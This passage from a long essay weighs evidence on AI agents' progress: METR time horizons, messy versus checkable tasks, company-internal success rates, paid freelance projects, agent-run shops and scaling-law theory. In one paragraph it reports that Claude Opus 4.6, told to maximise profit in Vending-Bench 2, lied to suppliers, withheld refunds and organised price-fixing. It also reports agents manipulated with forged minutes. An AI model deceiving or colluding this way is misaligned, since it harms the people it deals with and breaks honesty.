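If every recorded human completion time is too short by the same factor $c$, the true horizon is $c\,h_0\,2^{t/D}$, which is longer at every date but still doubles every $D$ months. The doubling time changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them faster than an ordinary professional would. If the true length is proportional to the recorded length raised to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1, the true doubling time is $D/\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 1.2, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of 3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the available data and asked METR for more.

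The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the human completion times do. When METR revised its collection of tasks, its time horizon estimate fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the old and new calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. "Doubling every 3.6 months" therefore applies to a particular collection of tasks, and another reasonable collection might give a pace of three or five months.

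A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models' time horizons were moving through this easier range, may have looked more impressive than it was. This would not explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes, and beyond that point difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed.

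Critics also suspect that developers train models on tasks like METR's. METR checked its results without the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the total. For most models the 50 percent horizon hardly changed, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model is generally strong at optimisation, which those problems require. METR's explanation, that a handful of tasks can have a large effect, is plausible. But a company can avoid the test tasks and still train heavily on similar work, and AI companies do train heavily on coding.

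### Why models lag on messy tasks

The gap between messy and tidy tasks has two main explanations. Messy tasks may be hard in themselves, because the necessary facts are hard to find, or training may have favoured tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. This works best when marking is quick, inexpensive and accurate. A model trained this way would improve faster at tidy tasks even if messy ones were no harder to learn.

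If AI agents do worse on messy tasks because of how they were trained, they should also do poorly on tidy tasks that developers have neglected, and the gap between messy and tidy tasks should shrink once developers find a way to reward good judgment. If messy tasks are hard in themselves, extra training on them should help much less than it helped with code, but giving the agent the missing facts should help a great deal. In that case, people should also do worse when they lack those facts, as METR's contractors did.

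Some evidence favours the training explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up. Progress did not speed up on another measure, WeirdML V2, which asks models to write programs that learn from unusual data. The task is fairly tidy, because a computer scores the results, but models must do it without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress therefore seems to have lagged on a tidy task that training neglected, as the training explanation predicts. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a speed-up reliably.

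The parallel trends that Kwa and colleagues found are harder to interpret. If training on checkable answers had caused the whole gap, the gap should have widened as that training spread, and it did not. But their data ended in early 2025, only months after developers began using such training on a large scale, so the data would not show a later widening.

*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark that compares models' and experts' scores for more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In another of his examples, a benchmark of realistic legal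 work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November.

These results are strong evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code, but weaker evidence about messy work as a whole. The benchmark of arguments gives the model everything it needs to read. It also measures agreement with experts, so it could not show that a model's judgment had become better than theirs. A model that scores 16 percent on the legal tasks still leaves most of them undone. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

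He also argues that answers vary by degree in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. That seems right where an expert can grade the answer. A researcher can read a proposed evaluation in an afternoon, and a company can pay for thousands of such grades, so the improvement METR saw in evaluation design is about what one would expect. AI can also carry over some skills it learns on tidy tasks, such as checking its own work.

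The two explanations are harder to separate when the feedback comes from events. If a program's tests take a minute, a developer can run them more than 500,000 times a year on one computer. A model that learned to run a business from yearly results would get one result a year from each business, and nobody could rerun the year to test a different decision. Training would be slow because the task is slow. Human managers face the same delay, but they reach useful conclusions from far fewer examples than current training methods need.

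Developers can avoid the wait by asking experienced managers to grade decisions as soon as a model makes them. This would teach the model much of what managers know. But it would also reward decisions that look sensible to managers, so a manager who has misjudged what customers want would give high marks to a model that made the same mistake.

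## How agents do in real jobs and businesses

Researchers at AI companies use agents for real work, and the companies can check afterwards how well the agents did. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

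No program exists to mark work like this, so OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, according to an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could find and dropped the uncertain ones, which probably excluded some of the messiest work, such as choosing a research direction. OpenAI has since updated the method. The September figures also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only unaided successes.

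The success rate also depends on what people choose to delegate. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of jobs writing code to run finished models ("serving" code). A researcher who requested equal numbers of each would see a 52 percent success rate. If she switched to three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to about 66 percent without any improvement in the agent. The rate could also fall without agents getting worse, since people who trust agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI noticed researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year, though high-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote.

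The difference between 79 and 25 percent is a little surprising, because writing code is supposed to be what agents do best. One possible reason is that an agent monitoring a run can see the relevant measurements, while serving code has to fit particular chips, other people's software and the company's traffic, most of which isn't described in a short request. The two kinds of job may also differ in length.

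Google published less optimistic findings in October. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, it found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research and said that humans were still involved where agents had automated parts of the work. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That 88 percent includes changes where an engineer typed one sentence of correction as well as changes where an engineer rewrote half the code, so it measures how often people had to step in, rather than how often the agents failed or how much work they saved.

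Agents evidently save their users a lot of work. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". METR's staff likewise found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America.

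More activity doesn't always mean more research, either. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum post about OpenAI's charts, that agent use had risen by about 900 percent since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need computing power, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this pattern to last. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. If he is right, even a 100 percent success rate on delegated tasks would be weak evidence that an agent could do the whole job.

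### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had already doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), drew a stronger conclusion from the two companies' data. Real work is far messier than benchmarks, he argues, so forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate how long a task AI can handle. He measures the overstatement as a ratio:

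$$R = \frac{\text{80\% horizon predicted from benchmarks}}{\text{80\% horizon in the company's own work}}.$$

Naam's numerator is a METR-style time horizon, which he converts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. His denominator is the length of task that a company's agents complete 80 percent of the time, which he estimates from the company's internal data. When both refer to the same model, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the numerator comes instead from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

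He also compares the companies' data with the best model available on September 1. Its ECI score converts to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

A rough calculation shows that the twelve-minute figure is compatible with a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The calculation treats each of OpenAI's bands as a single task length at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits METR's logistic curve through the two points.

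| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On the October curve, success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter, reaching 80 percent at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. From March to October, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Naam similarly observes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

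If internal horizons were 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but grew equally fast, real work would stay about a year and a half behind the benchmarks, since 33 is about five doublings and METR's pace is one doubling every 3.6 months. A widening gap is more serious, because it means that progress on benchmarks carries over less and less to real work.

But the 80 percent figures are unreliable. Both bands lie far above 16 minutes, so the calculation extends the curve well beyond the data. If agents had completed 30 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the curve would have been steeper and the 80 percent horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. Data on short tasks would give a better estimate. Until such data are available, the growth in the 50 percent horizon is better evidence, and it is roughly as fast as the growth METR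 measured before 2026.

Naam records three objections to his argument. One is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is fair, since converting a mixture of benchmarks into hours adds another estimate, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove the gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Nobody can convert that estimate into a time horizon, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

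The remaining objection is that researchers sometimes delegate impossible tasks, such as fixing a software bug that is really a hardware fault, while METR tries to remove such tasks. If 15 percent of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the same rough calculation would put the 80 percent horizon on the rest at about 34 minutes instead of 16. That would cut the ratio between the two groups' horizons roughly in half, but the gap would still be large.

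More of the gap may come from whose time is being measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, one of OpenAI's hours corresponds to 5 to 18 of METR's, and a ratio of 33 shrinks to between 2 and 7. This would not answer Naam's criticism of the forecasts, because an agent that replaces an employee has to compete with someone who knows the project. But it would mean that much of the difficulty he attributes to the messiness of the real world comes from not knowing a particular workplace, which agents could learn if they had access and a good memory.

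### Paid projects with a complete brief

The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do real work when they are given the necessary facts. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. They bought 240 finished projects from experienced freelancers, together with the client's brief and any files the freelancer had worked from. The projects include an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon, architectural drawings, a small video game and an interactive chart of survey data. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $630. The median time was 11.5 hours.

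An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to produce the same kind of result. Human evaluators compare the two and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking with a client, working in a team, or waiting a long time to judge its success.

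The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent. These were cheaper than average, so Manus would have earned about $1,700 of the $144,000 that the whole collection cost. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 99 projects, or 41.3 percent. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21 percent.

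The early failures were mostly crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the failed work, such as drawings that looked like a child's. They found that 36 percent was incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. In 18 percent the files were corrupt or in the wrong format, and in 15 percent the parts were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between pictures. Some work had several faults. A person would notice most of these faults by opening the file, but agents in 2025 often couldn't look at a video or 3D model they had just made, so they had to reason about how it would turn out instead of checking it.

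The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on how much real work agents can do. The projects were chosen because clients had paid for them, and human judges mark them, so the result isn't an artefact of automatic scoring. Half the projects took more than 11 hours, compared with Naam's 12 minutes. Fable 5.2 matched professionals on two fifths of the whole collection, though it may have passed mainly on the shorter projects.

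The index can't measure how agents cope with incomplete briefs, because Mazeika and colleagues needed briefs complete enough to judge the results. It also leaves out clients who don't know what they want until they see something they don't want. Such clients are the most awkward part of freelancing, and businesses have to deal with them every day.

### Shops, a cafe and a charity drive

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, reviewed the year's evidence about general AI in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in July 2026. The evidence includes models that complete a professional's full day of software work and Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80 percent of its code. Wiblin finds it impressive but less decisive than it first looks, since models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. He counts the nature of the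 gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. He thinks the best attempts to measure this gap are some rather odd experiments in which agents run businesses and events.

Most of the businesses come from one small company, Andon Labs. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to rent. It has to find products, order them by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each decision is easy, but a full run involves so many that it takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and finished with less than it started with.

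Andon Labs made the simulation harsher in November 2025 with Vending-Bench 2, in which some suppliers quote inflated prices or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended the simulated year with an average of $5,478, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. Models had become reliable enough to stay in business for a year, but they made far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn. A simulation can compare models fairly because they all face the same suppliers, but its designers decide what can happen in it.

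In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which the staff called Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests such as Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money, and its net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better software for tracking stock and customers, and extra shops in New York and London. By then, the weeks in which the business lost money on its sales had largely stopped.

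The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a version of the shop in its own newsroom, where the agent gave away most of its stock, bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt. The technology was much the same as in Anthropic's offices, and the main difference was that investigative journalists had set out to break it.

The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage since April 2025, gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat, sets them an open-ended goal, and lets the public watch. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised roughly $2,000 in about a month. They then had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. In June 2025, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park. Although the turnout was modest, the agents had to find a place, advertise, and recruit a human host because they couldn't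 attend. Spectators could send the agents advice for part of the time, so these results don't show what agents can achieve on their own.

In spring 2026 Andon Labs moved on to having AI agents run physical businesses with human employees. It gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna interviewed people by phone and hired staff. Another agent, Mona, managed a cafe in Stockholm with human baristas, and successfully arranged its permits and suppliers. The Associated Press reported that the cafe took about $5,700 in its first few weeks, and that less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, mostly because of setup costs.

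Each of these cases is a single business, and new cafes often lose money under human managers too. Without a comparable cafe run by a first-time human manager, nobody can say how much of the loss is due to AI. The cases are more useful for studying how agents fail, because the logs record the information an agent had when it made each mistake.

### Which failures come from detail

A failure counts in favour of the argument from detail if the agent lacked, or failed to find, a fact that would have changed the best action. Some of Claudius's mistakes fit this description. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius began stocking "specialty metal items". It could have found their costs with one search, but it quoted prices without checking and sold many of them at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic required Claudius to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery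 times before promising anything. This led to higher prices and longer waits but far fewer losses. The lesson is similar to the one Salvatier learned about guide holes, but Claudius needed someone else to notice the problem and write the rule.

Another case was closer to Dreyfus's example of the horse with an allergy. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures in the United States. The agents' training data covered much of the internet and almost certainly included text about that law, but they failed to recognise that it mattered here.

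Other mistakes were failures of judgment that more information would not have prevented, because Claudius already had every relevant fact. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. It kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from the fridge next to it. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too willing to please. Developers can train this fault away, and the later results suggest that they partly have.

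Training too hard in the other direction causes different problems. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance in Vending-Bench 2. The model promised refunds that it never paid, lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and, in a version with competing machines, organised a price-fixing ring. This was not a failure to handle detail, because the model understood its surroundings well enough to exploit them.

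Mona's clearest weakness in running the cafe was lost memory. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, because Mona lost access to earlier orders once they fell outside that limit. Better notes should help, and a stock list would have prevented the second case of gloves.

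But limited memory doesn't explain every failure that looks like forgetting. In the original Vending-Bench, agents often assumed that a delivery had arrived because the supplier had given that date, tried to fetch goods that weren't there, and then began to behave erratically. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment the agent's memory filled up. The breakdowns began with a false belief that the agent didn't check against the machine, and the growing record of its own confusion probably made matters worse, as in the experiments on self-conditioning.

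Failures caused by manipulation are harder to classify. The journalists persuaded the newsroom's agent to set all its prices to zero, partly by showing it forged minutes of a board meeting. In Anthropic's office, an employee almost got an impostor installed as chief executive by claiming that the staff had elected him. One could call these failures to notice a detail, such as the minutes being forged. But a human shopkeeper would not need to examine the minutes, because an order to give everything away is suspicious no matter who it comes from.

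Adding a supervisor did little to help. Anthropic's chief-executive agent approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, probably because it ran on the same kind of model as the agent it was supervising and shared its weaknesses. People who want something from an agent, such as dishonest customers, will keep looking for such weaknesses, which is a difficulty that warped boards and chaotic weather don't pose. Human cashiers face it too, but they don't all fall for the same tricks, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy until its developer fixes it.

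## What scaling laws imply about a detailed world

Anthropic's shops mostly stopped losing money after they got newer models and better software. Someone who thinks the world is too detailed for AI can accept this and still argue that a larger model is no better able than a smaller one to obtain the missing facts or compute with them, so scale will not close the gap. Researchers have measured the effects of scale more carefully than almost anything else about AI, but they have mostly measured how well models predict text.

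*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that prediction error falls along smooth curves as models, data and computing power grow, with trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers now often write the relationship in a form that DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

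The *loss* $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss due to the model being too small, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss due to too little training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain if $N$ and $D$ were both infinite. The loss above $E$ is called the *reducible loss*.

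DeepMind trained over 400 models and estimated $E$ at 1.69, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This means the model gave the right token a probability of 14 percent (as a geometric mean). A perfect predictor would reach only 18 percent, and the four-point difference covers everything that Chinchilla had left to learn from text.

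The numbers are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that DeepMind's fit was inconsistent with the company's two other analyses of its results. The replication's own fit puts the floor at about 1.82. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that the formula often fits worse than separate curves for size and data, and that it has little theoretical support. The formula summarises the models that people have trained well, but using it to predict the performance of models a thousand times larger is riskier.

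### What the floor measures

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines $E$ as the average uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities given the preceding text. This is narrower than the part of the world's detail that no model can ever capture. For web pages from August 2026, the paper uses a working value equivalent to 0.46 bits per byte. A byte is roughly one English character and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a perfect predictor would face a little less than half a coin toss of uncertainty per character.

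That is a fact about writing, so $E$ doesn't directly measure how unpredictable the world is. Part of $E$ comes from choices that have nothing to do with the world, such as whether an author will write "big" or "large". $E$ also leaves out details that nobody writes down, such as the grain of Salvatier's boards.

The floor also depends on the context the model is given. If a text says "I put the board on the floor and saw that it bent to the", any model, however large, may do little better than chance at choosing between "left" and "right". A model given a photograph of the board could get it right every time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor into a "resolvable" part, which more context would remove, and a "subjective" part, which would remain. More parameters and more training data reduce neither part.

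The sceptics are right that no amount of scale will let a model deduce which way a particular board bends if that information isn't available to it. But a camera can supply the information, and an agent that has one is not limited by the floor for text alone. Researchers also cannot observe the floor, $E$, directly, and their estimates can depend on the formula they fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of computer code, and one put the floor well above zero while the other put it almost at zero.

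### What each improvement costs

Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget $C$ has to choose between a larger model and more data. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, works out the best choice. At that point the two reducible terms stay in a fixed ratio, and together they shrink as

$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

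Halving the reducible loss therefore multiplies the computing power required by $2^{1/\gamma}$. A widely quoted exponent is 0.05, which seems to imply that each halving takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much computing power.

That figure applies to the total loss rather than the reducible loss. The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) records that Kaplan and colleagues got their exponent of 0.050 by fitting a curve with no floor, so it describes the total loss. If the floor is anywhere near 1.69, no amount of computing power can halve a total loss of 1.94. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. DeepMind's estimates give a $\gamma$ of 0.15 and imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times more computing power. The replication's estimates imply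 about 50 times more.

Cutting the reducible loss to an eighth would still take about 700,000 times more computing power, at 90 times per halving. But each halving takes the same multiple, so if computing power grows exponentially, the reducible loss halves at regular intervals.

### Three theories of the curve

Several theories derive the power law for loss from the structure of the data, and each gives a different mathematical meaning to the idea that the world is detailed.

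For Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, what matters is the number of independent ways in which situations can vary, counting only variations that affect the prediction. Call this number $d$. Picture the situations as points in a $d$-dimensional space, which the network divides into small regions, fitting a flat surface in each. Regions of width $s$ require about $s^{-d}$ parameters. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$, and squaring that gives a loss proportional to $s^4$, so

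$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

Halving the regions' width cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth. This takes four times as many parameters in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction on networks that learned artificial functions with a known number of inputs. The prediction fits language models less well, because they improve faster than the dimension of their data would suggest. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for language, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions, while the measured number was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because $4/d$ is only a lower bound on the exponent, and data with extra structure is easier to learn. An exponent of 0.34, from the fit with a floor, would imply only about 12 dimensions, a larger mismatch.

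Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, counts facts instead of dimensions. His learner meets one fact at a time, remembers it perfectly, and makes a mistake only when it meets a fact it has never seen. If fact $i$ comes up with probability $\theta_i$, the chance of a mistake after $n$ examples is

$$\sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n.$$

Suppose there are infinitely many facts and their frequencies follow *Zipf's law*, a pattern common in language, with $\theta_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. The error then falls roughly as $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. When $a = 1$, the error is about $0.886/\sqrt{n}$. When $a = 0.1$, rare facts come up much more often, and the error is about $1.18\,n^{-1/11}$. The table compares both cases with a small world of 1,000 equally common facts.

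| Examples seen | Error with 1,000 equally common facts | Error with endless facts, $a = 1$ | Error with endless facts, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.89% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.09% | 34% |

The small world is hard at first, but the learner eventually learns all of it. In the endless worlds, the learner keeps improving but always has more to learn. Halving the error takes four times as many examples when $a$ is 1 and about 2,000 times as many when $a$ is 0.1. After $n$ examples, most of the remaining mistakes concern facts that come up about once in $n$ examples, so a learner that has seen a million examples fails mainly on one-in-a-million facts.

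Hutter conjectures that the small scaling exponents seen in practice require data of "unbounded complexity". If he is right, scaling laws are evidence that the world has more detail than any model can represent. His analysis uses a learner that only memorises, which he admits is a wholly unrealistic picture of a neural network.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces facts with *quanta*, small skills or pieces of knowledge that a network either has or lacks. In its model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies follow a power law and each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law as the network grows.

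To test the idea, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. Each puzzle was to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly once they were large enough, but their average loss fell smoothly with size because the sudden gains came at different sizes. In real language models, they found that predictions of a few words improved in one jump, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. Each of those words may depend on many skills, or skills may not come in indivisible pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theoretical model gets the exponents for network size about right but usually underestimates those for training time.

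### How far the curve reveals the world

It is hard to choose between the theories because they predict the same shape of curve. Novikov shows that quite different mechanisms produce this curve, so its shape reveals little about what is happening inside the learner. He argues that the shape mainly reflects how often different situations occur.

A power law in the loss does not by itself prove that the data has a long tail of rare facts. Barkeshli and colleagues trained neural networks to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points, where no connection was much more common than another, and loss still followed a power law. The result is compatible with Hutter's conjecture, though, because the conjecture concerns exponents below a half, and loss fell with an exponent of about 0.75 in the amount of data.

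Direct evidence also suggests that, for language, the long tail matters less than context. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, built artificial languages with and without a long tail. The tail changed how fast networks learned to classify texts, but not how fast their next-word predictions improved in the long run. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly the next word in real text becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of what came before, and how quickly the statistical link between two words fades with distance. From these measurements alone, they predicted the data exponents of small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and the predictions matched the observed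 values. They argue that more data helps mainly because it lets a model use words further back in the text.

In each of these theories, a richer world is slower to learn, but a learner with more resources keeps improving until it reaches the error floor. When Hutter applied his model to the words of a real book, where the list of words is finite, the error eventually fell even faster than the power law, because the learner was running out of rare words to get wrong. The claim that "more scale does not change this" is false for facts that stay true and appear somewhere in the training data.

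The claim does much better on other facts. Training data and working life differ in how often things come up, which Novikov treats as a problem of its own. If fact $k$ matters in a share $p_k$ of an agent's decisions but makes up a share $\pi_k$ of its training examples, the error that remains after $D$ examples is

$$\sum_k p_k (1-\pi_k)^D.$$

A fact about one firm's customers may have a $\pi_k$ of zero, and then its term stays at $p_k$ however large $D$ becomes. Facts that change cause a similar problem. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) uses essentially the same model as Hutter's and describes texts as partial accounts of an unlimited body of "immutable" knowledge, which excludes facts such as the location of an idle forklift. In a version of Novikov's model where the learner masters a situation with probability $w$ and forgets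 it with probability $u$, the curve levels off at $w/(w+u)$. A fact going out of date has the same effect as the learner forgetting it. If $w$ is nine times $u$, the learner would level off at 90 percent and would have to look things up to do better.

### The bitter lesson in a big world

Richard Sutton, co-author of the big world hypothesis, also wrote the essay people cite most often in favour of scale. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power, namely search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The lesson is bitter for researchers who had hoped their own understanding would make the difference. In chess, large-scale search won while many researchers were trying to encode how masters think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge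 of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton bases both ideas on the complexity of the world, although one seems to make scale sufficient and the other seems to make it hopeless. He argues in the essay that space, objects and other agents are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, likewise gives reality's "apparently unbounded complexity" as one reason why general learning methods have won. An engineer doesn't have time to write a rule for every exception, but a learning program can keep learning as long as it has data and computing power.

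According to the big world hypothesis, learning is also never complete, so an agent that stops learning will eventually meet something it cannot handle. Sutton therefore favours scaling up systems that learn from their own experience, and has little enthusiasm for scaling up models that learn to imitate human writing and then stop learning. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models do not really follow the bitter lesson because they depend on a supply of human knowledge. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics has since moved them some way towards learning from experience, but they still usually stop learning at release.

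### One shared model of reality

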